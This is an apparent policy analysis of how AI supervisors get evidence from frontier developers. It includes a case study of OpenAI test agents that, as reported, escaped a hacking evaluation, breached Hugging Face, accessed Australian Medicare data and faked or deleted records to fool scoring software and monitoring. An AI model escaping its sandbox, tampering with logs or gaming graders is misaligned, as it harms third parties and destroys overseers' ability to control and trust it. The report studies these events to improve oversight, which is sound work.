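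Supporters of usage reporting argue that supervisors can get much of the information they need without reading anyone's conversations. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data, which it uses to follow the economy without publishing individual purchases. An AI company could similarly sort requests into categories and report only monthly totals for each industry and region.

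Totals can still identify a customer if a group is small. If a region has only one water company, the figure for water companies in that region describes that company alone. The usual remedy is to combine or withhold small groups, which protects the customer but could hide the dependence a supervisor is looking for. For critical services, it makes more sense to ask the organisations directly, since whether a water company uses a model is much less sensitive than what its staff type into it.

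Aggregation also works badly for rare events. Twenty attempts to design a weapon would not be noticeable in a monthly total of 10 million requests. Someone has to examine individual conversations to find them, and at present the company does this. People can also volunteer their conversations for research, but attackers are unlikely to take part. Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring usage only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

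Aggregated data would help most with questions about adoption and dependence. The data would still rely on how the company itself sorts requests, so either an auditor would have to check a sample under strict confidentiality or the supervisor would have to compare the totals with a business survey.

### Grading the three external-use items

These grades keep the earlier assumptions and add one, that the developer publishes accounts of the misuse it detects.

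| Item | European AI Office | California | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and sectors | Not available | Not available | Neither routinely receives numbers of users by sector and country |
| Detected misuse | Reported by the developer only | Reported by the developer only | Both can read the published cases, but no outsider has checked the count or the search |
| Dependence of critical services | Not available | Not available | Neither has a list of the services that rely on the model or how fast they could switch |

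A separate row for finance would get a higher grade on the first item, because the Cambridge survey obtained its figures independently of the developers. But the survey counted the organisations that used each developer's models and did not show how many people used a particular model. Participation was also voluntary.

For the third item, the best sources are the critical services. A financial supervisor can require a bank to list the models it relies on, including those inside products it buys, and to test how long a switch would take. If the supervisor passed the results to the AI Office, the office would have evidence obtained independently of the developer, though it would still be relying on the bank's own account until someone observed the test. Hospitals and utilities would need supervisors with similar powers and the staff to use them.

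## Learning about incidents

Usage figures help a supervisor estimate how much harm a failure could do, while incident reports show which failures have already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include near misses as well as events that caused harm. As of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition. The laws define incidents more narrowly than the paper does and leave out many of the events a supervisor would want to hear about.

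### What developers must report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. California's deadlines below come from Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025).

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
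|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | The state's new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the Code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
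| US federal law | No duty specific to AI developers | None | None |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has longer to report.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

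Only general rules apply at the federal level. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 describes the main ones. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to disclose it if no personal data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

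One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A separate Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. Neither had become law by early December. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California could accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard were at least as strict.

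### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. Hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What happened or came out |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet |
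| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |
| 23 July | The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it |
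| 29 July | Hugging Face published its technical account |
| 10 August | A California official said that the event fell below the state's reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its own report, and two outside research groups published another |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI |

The two early warnings became public only in August, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes both. Most of the July dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

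OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. A few days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI staff had found while investigating a problem on their own network. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that was when OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same attack. Hugging Face's security team therefore produced the first public evidence, and a less watchful victim might have produced none.

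### Why California received no report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The three harm categories clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is more debatable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording that Arnold and Llerena quote excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest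 requirement to meet would be that catastrophic risk materially increased.

When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later found that the agents had looked for ways to fake or delete records of them, and had sometimes succeeded. The agents were mainly trying to fool the software that scored the test, so a lawyer could still dispute whether they deceived OpenAI. But this evidence appeared 16 days after the state gave its view at the hearing. The law makes a report depend on already knowing that an event is reportable, but officials may need an investigation to find that out.

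The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary, and OpenAI had already published more than that.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI's notification two days after the company's public announcement but would not give details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The AI Office could not yet enforce the rules.

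Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the duty may apply only once a company has put a model on the market, as The Next Web reads it. OpenAI said that an internal research model had led the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. If every agent had run on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, the company could have argued more easily that it did not have to report the breach.

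OpenAI's handling of two other incidents suggests that the threshold is unclear in practice.

- **A German wiki.** Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a site for programmers, as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).
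- **RubyGems.** In September the Commission knew about an incident involving this software repository and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be.

In November, Commissioner Virkkunen said that the companies had filed the reports the law requires. Either OpenAI had reported on RubyGems by then, or she did not count it as a serious incident, but the public record doesn't show which.

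The AI Office was not satisfied with the formal notices and public reports. It requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### What the outside investigators could not examine

The best public evidence on the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

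OpenAI agreed to the investigation voluntarily and set its limits:

- **Dates.** The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first warning in May and everything OpenAI did after the attack.
- **Subjects.** The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. Mission Local adds that they agreed not to assess how well the safeguards had worked.
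- **Text.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from what the report itself points out.

The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

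METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It also says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this influence is reassuring. But a body with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether the company would invite it back.

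The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a think tank, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" was still an open question. A supervisor would need to know this to decide whether to let the tests resume.

### The Australian Medicare portal

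California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One of the websites was a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

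OpenAI notified the government at least 72 days after the access. It did not know about the access for at least the first month. After discovering it in August, OpenAI took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on the date of discovery. Until then, officials who depended on OpenAI for the news could not have checked what the agents had seen or closed the route they used.

None of the AI reporting duties in the table would have reliably shortened the wait. Those duties require developers to report to authorities in California, New York or the EU, but not to tell the organisation whose systems their agents entered.

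### Where the information gets lost

In both cases the developer was slow to notice. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident and at least a month to find the Australian access. It had noticed the agents reaching the internet in May, but did not treat this as a reason to stop. Even with a duty to report, a company won't report an incident it has missed or misjudged. Better monitoring by developers would address this, and outsiders who watch their own systems can catch incidents that developers still miss.

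Sometimes a developer notices an incident but has no duty to report it, as with Hugging Face and the state of California. Many incidents may fall below the reporting threshold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Most of these losses of control may have harmed nobody, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims. Changing the trigger for reporting would bring such incidents to officials' attention.

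A developer may also report an incident without handing over the records needed to investigate it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office to share information. Its published report on Hugging Face also left out the instructions its staff had given the agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders cannot judge how far the task encouraged the attack. A lower reporting threshold would not help in such cases, because the supervisor already knows about the incident. The supervisor needs the developer to preserve its records, and it needs a right to see them.

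If a company reports nothing, a supervisor can't tell whether there was no incident, the company missed one, or the company kept quiet about one. KQED made this point in July about Google DeepMind, Meta and several other companies that had disclosed no escapes. Meta has since disclosed that its systems hacked into places they should not have.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, 18 September 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for changes to the American and European rules. The right-hand column applies each recommendation to the summer's events.

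| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Officials could have heard in May or June that agents were reaching the internet |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The use of an unreleased model would not have put the duty in doubt |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI could not have chosen the dates and subjects |
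| Make agents easier to trace to their developer | Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI before 16 July |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators would have had a more complete record |
| Pilot safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI would have had less to fear from describing its 80 losses of control |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Somebody outside OpenAI would have checked the repairs, and other developers would have learned from them |

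The main objection to near-miss reporting is that it would produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that not every near miss, anomaly or false alarm deserves a formal report, and that voluntary channels suit the less serious ones better. A supervisor with a small staff could easily overlook an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

The number of reports depends heavily on how the rules define an incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to file about 700 reports if each agent's behaviour counted as an incident, but only one if connected behaviour counted as a single incident. At one report per loss of control, OpenAI would have filed fewer than two a week even if all of its roughly 80 losses of control had happened in one year.

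Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting effort to the event. A wide range of events could require only a short notice, with a fuller account to follow if officials ask for it or once the company has dealt with the problem. Companies could also combine and anonymise reports of less serious cases. This answers most of the Forum's concern, although a supervisor could not tell from anonymous totals that one company was having far more escapes than the others.

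Voluntary sharing between companies is a weak substitute for reporting incidents to government. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. The sharing may help engineers fix problems, but a government supervisor can't check what is shared.

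Tracing agents to their developers would help most when the developer hasn't noticed an incident. Researchers could link OpenAI to the agents that visited the German wiki because those agents identified themselves, while Hugging Face didn't know for days whose agents had attacked it. But an agent trying to hide may remove or fake its label, so victims would need a way to verify labels.

The rules on preserved data also have to account for agents that tamper with their records. METR found small fabrications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer should therefore keep a second copy of the logs where the agents can't reach it. Keeping everything for years would be expensive, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the transcripts also contain trade secrets. A rule could require long storage only after an alert, and a shorter period for everything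 else that is still long enough to cover late discoveries. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had no record left of the June intrusion it discovered in August.

A thorough investigation would also take far longer than METR had. METR estimates that finding the root cause of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months and would require deep access to models and training data, according to The Decoder. Independent investigation therefore makes sense only for the most serious cases.

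A company that reports a failure gives regulators and victims evidence they can use in court, so it has a reason to write as little as possible. Safe harbours are meant to address this risk, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggested protection from liability. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the risk more concrete, because the complaint includes the number the company gave the Attorney General's office.

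But protection that is too broad would stop victims from suing. If reporting an attack shielded a company from a lawsuit by Hugging Face, a careless company could avoid liability by filing a report. A narrower protection would stop officials from using a prompt and complete report as evidence for a fine, but they could still act on evidence from elsewhere, and victims could still sue. Companies would still have some reason to be cautious about reporting, since officials could use a report to work out where to look. That is probably why GovAI recommends a pilot first.

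The EU rules require a developer to describe the measures it proposes after a serious incident, but GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons across the industry. A supervisor can read that a company has improved its monitoring and still not know whether the new monitoring would have caught the last escape. To find out, the supervisor could ask the company to run the new system on the preserved logs from July while an outsider watches.

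### Grading the three incident items

These grades are based on the same assumptions as before. They exclude accounts that a developer publishes voluntarily, because the developer can choose which incidents to describe.

| Item | European AI Office | California | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Reported by the developer only | Not available | The EU requires reports of serious incidents, though not of near misses, while the known escapes fell below California's threshold or outside its law |
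| Logs | Not available | Not available | Neither routinely receives the original records |
| Corrective action | Reported by the developer only | Not available | EU reports must describe the company's measures, but no outsider has to test them |

A separate row for the Hugging Face breach would have higher grades on the first item. METR reached its own conclusions about the agents' behaviour from transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and Hugging Face published independent evidence from its own systems. The grades on the third item would not change, because the repairs were outside METR's scope.

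The AI Office could formally request the logs, and an outside investigator could compare them with the developer's account. A supervisor who wanted independent evidence would have to get it from the organisations that the agents entered. Hugging Face kept detailed records of the intrusion, but smaller victims may not have any.

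## Testing how far the assessment rests on developers' reports

Once all fifteen items are graded, a supervisor can count how many depend only on the developer's own reports. But the count is easy to misread, and it doesn't show which gap matters most or who could close it.

### Counting the grades

| Evidence class | European AI Office | California |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | 7 | 12 |
| Reported by the developer only | 7 | 2 |
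| Checked by an outsider through access the developer granted | 1 | 1 |
| Obtained independently of the developer | 0 | 0 |

The AI Office relies on the developer alone for seven of the fifteen items (47%). California does so for only two (13%), because it receives so few of the items. Of the items each receives, the developer is the only source for seven of the AI Office's eight (88%) and two of California's three (67%). The difference between these last two percentages is not very meaningful, because California's is based on only three items.

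Of the information each supervisor has, an outsider has checked only the results on dangerous capabilities. In both cases, that outsider was the UK AI Security Institute, which tested a model that the developer supplied voluntarily.

The count for the AI Office also depends on the assumptions behind the grades.

| Assumption | Not available | Developer only | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As graded | 7 | 7 | 1 |
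| The British institute does not test the model | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| The developer stops publishing misuse cases and AI's share of its research | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| The Office formally requests the post-training compute, the list of internal models, their permissions and the incident logs, and receives them all | 3 | 11 | 1 |

In the last row, the Office's use of its legal powers raises the share that rests on the developer alone from 47% to 73%. The Office would still be better off, because a developer's own list of internal models is more useful than no list. The share is therefore a poor target, since a supervisor could lower it by asking fewer questions.

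None of the items reached the highest class, although outsiders do produce evidence without waiting for a developer's report. For example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills that could speed up AI research. They also warn that these skills are becoming harder to measure, so even a supervisor with its own testers may learn less from each test than before.

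### One company figure in three documents

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model succeeded in 12% of simulated cyberattacks. The developer repeats the figure in its system card, the document that developers publish about a new model, and a newspaper quotes the card. An assessor now has a regulatory filing, a technical document and a news report that agree because they all repeat one measurement.

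When two sources copy a figure from a third, counting them as three separate sources makes the figure look far more reliable than it is. Three independent sources that were each wrong one time in ten would all be wrong only one time in 1,000, but if two of them copied the other, all three would be wrong one time in ten.

The same outside evaluation can also appear in two publications. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic printed the same text in the model's system card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The two publications count as one piece of evidence, which belongs in the class "checked by an outsider through access the developer granted", with a note that the company could edit the text.

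A review may also rest partly on the company's own figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company. A reviewer who reads a staff survey can check the company's reasoning from it, but not whether the staff answered accurately.

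An assessor can avoid double-counting by recording who made each measurement, when, and on which version of the model. Two documents count as two sources only if they are based on different measurements.

### False, selective and mistaken reports

A developer's report can be wrong or misleading for different reasons, and each needs a different check. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and two give alarming results.

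- **False reporting.** The developer knowingly describes the two alarming results as safe. Comparing the report with the original logs would expose this.
- **Selective reporting.** The developer reports the eight safe results accurately and leaves out the other two. An auditor who compared all eight with the logs would find no errors. To discover the omission, the auditor needs a list of every test the developer ran.
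- **Honest error.** A fault in the scoring software makes the two alarming results look safe, and the developer reports all ten in good faith. The list is complete and the report matches the recorded scores, so somebody has to rescore or repeat the tests.

Fines work better against false reporting than against selective reporting, because a company that leaves out results can often say that nobody asked for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Governor Newsom's working group, used the example of the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. It concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient", as quoted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

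Selective publication can also affect who gets criticised. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research work than benchmarks suggest. He largely left Anthropic's models out of his comparison because the company had not released figures of the same detail and quality, though it may have good reasons for that. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, which measures how well they predict text. If each company picks its own measure of progress, outsiders can't compare the companies. A supervisor can prevent this by asking every company the same questions.

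In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement doesn't prove that either made a mistake, but a supervisor who had read only the company's report would not have known that experts with access to private evidence saw the threshold question as open.

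### Deciding which gap to close first

A supervisor can't close every gap at once, so it needs to estimate how much each missing piece of information would improve its decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the harm is 100 units. A safeguard that removes the danger completely costs 20 units.

Without more information, the supervisor's better choice is to do nothing, because that leads to an average loss of 10% × 100 = 10, while ordering the safeguard costs 20.

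With a perfect test, the supervisor would order the safeguard only for a dangerous model, so the average loss would be 10% × 20 = 2.

Now suppose the supervisor has only a developer's report, which misses half the dangerous cases but never raises a false alarm. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the report reveals it, which adds 5% × 20 = 1 to the average loss. There is another 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the report misses it, which adds 5% × 100 = 5 and brings the average loss to 6.

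| Evidence | Expected loss | Value of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| Report that misses half the dangerous cases | 6 | 4 |
| Perfect test | 2 | 8 |

The weaker report has half the value of the perfect test. It would be worth paying up to 4 units to replace the report with the test, but no more. The general formula is:

Value = chance of danger × share of dangerous cases caught × (harm − cost of the safeguard)

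The 10% and the 100 are guesses, but changing them would still leave the weaker report with half the value of the test, as long as the supervisor would take no action either without information or after a reassuring report. The formula also assumes no false alarms. If the report wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, the supervisor would order unnecessary safeguards at an average cost of 90% × 10% × 20 = 1.8, and the report's value would fall from 4 to 2.2.

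The result changes if the safeguard costs 5 instead of 20. The supervisor should then order it for every model, because 5 is less than the expected harm of 10. A reassuring report that misses half the dangerous cases would lower the chance of danger only to about 5.3% (5 cases in 95), leaving an expected harm of 5.3. That is still more than the safeguard costs, so the report would be worth nothing because the supervisor should order the safeguard anyway. A perfect test would still save 4.5. A supervisor should therefore check whether it could require a cheap safeguard from everyone before paying for better evidence.

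On the worked list, the internal models and their permissions probably come first. The developer can compile both with little effort, and they could reveal a model whose risks nobody outside the company is examining. Incident logs take a lot of work to review, so the supervisor could require developers to preserve them now, but read them itself only after an incident. The compute used in post-training ranks lower, because capability tests measure its effects more directly. A supervisor worried about banks failing together would start instead with the services that depend on the model.

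### What each remedy can verify

Newsom's working group called its principle "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and others defend this approach in their Carnegie report, and say California must also prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the worked assessment, California has verified evidence for only one of fifteen items, and a foreign institute verified it.

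Supervisors have several ways to increase that number.

| Remedy | What it can verify | Who pays | Who chooses the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under the White House Accord | Whether the company's safety controls work as it describes | The company | The company |
| Audit by a registered Californian auditor | Compliance with state law | Probably the company | Probably the company, from the state's register |
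| Evaluators inside the company | Training, unreleased models and internal records, within agreed limits | Sometimes the company, sometimes the evaluator | The company |
| Whistleblower | Whether the company has hidden something the person knows about | Nobody, but the employee may lose a job | Nobody |
| Compulsory investigation | Documents and testimony about a suspected breach | The public | The government |
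| Continuous supervision | Anything within the supervisor's legal remit, over a long period | The public, or the industry through a levy | The government |

Auditors, evaluators and supervisors all depend on records held by the developer, so most of their findings would count as checked by an outsider, not as independent. They could still expose false or selective reports, provided they can choose which records to examine.

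### Audits

Audits are common in other industries but new to frontier AI. Illinois is due to require them from 2028. In California, Newsom has signed two bills on outside checks, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The register would make it easier to identify qualified, independent auditors, but it doesn't by itself require developers to hire one.

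In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, major developers promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. They have until the end of the year to hire auditors. No law requires them to keep the promise, so the main penalty for breaking it would be embarrassment.

An audit also needs something precise to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

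Many of the commitments contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". If a company promises only to consider a pause, an auditor can confirm that a meeting took place but can't find a breach, even if the model was dangerous. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, so an outside auditor might find few internal checks to build on. Some companies have revised their frameworks since then, but an auditor would still have to check first whether each commitment is specific enough to test.

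### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can examine models long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is one of these evaluators and so benefits from this conclusion, but the dates of the incident support it.

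Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By early December, the arrangements were at very different stages.

| Evaluator and company | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 15 October | Six staff have access; METR published an assessment on 5 November |
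| SecureBio at Anthropic | 15 October | Has begun a review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | 18 September | Partnership at an early stage in mid-October |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 13 November | Six-week pilot due to start in early December |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 16 November | Four-month assessment agreed, with two reports to follow |
| METR at OpenAI | 16 November | Two assessments planned, the first on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
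| Goodfire at OpenAI | 16 November | Agreement to study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. Its members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what was redacted.

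In the first assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations.

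This assessment doesn't change the grade for AI's share of research, because METR studied how much faster the research went, while Anthropic's index estimates how much of the work Claude leads. But a row on the speed of Anthropic's research would belong in the class "checked by an outsider".

OpenAI set narrower terms. In its pilot, Transluce will get access to a few models, selected safety tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not "employee-like" access. Transluce may not publish results on models that exist only inside the company, which are the models supervisors know least about. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

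Apollo Research will send six people to test four claims about whether models work against their developer's intentions. One claim is that no model has attempted this during internal use. A single transcript could disprove that claim, but confirming it is harder. If the evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts contained one. This calculation would not hold if OpenAI chose the transcripts.

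The evaluators also can't speak freely with staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

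Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each evaluator different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support the main facts. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. His criticism seems fair, since Transluce itself denies having the access Altman described.

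Evaluators' financial ties to developers also raise questions about their independence. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture for its work, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

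Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet that test, but an evaluator that could lose other business with a developer still has a reason to avoid a harsh report. An open letter from evaluators, which Tom's Guide describes, therefore calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Charities avoid that conflict but still need funding. One remedy would be to fund evaluations through a fee on every large developer and let a public body choose the evaluators.

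An evaluator with METR's level of access that studied every topic could in principle check 12 of the 15 items. The three on external use would still be hard to check, because customer data is off limits and much of the evidence is outside the company. But the AI Office would gain little from a redacted report alone. It would also need the full findings in confidence, or at least a list of what the evaluators checked for each item.

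### Whistleblowers and compulsory investigations

Employees can reveal things that an evaluator never thought to ask about. They may know of a test the company left out of a report or a model it left off a list. They are less useful for catching honest errors, which they may share with their colleagues.

Events at OpenAI show why the law needs to protect employees' contact with evaluators as well as with officials. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell from public statements who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid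 to speak. If so, evaluators could lose information even if the dismissals were justified.

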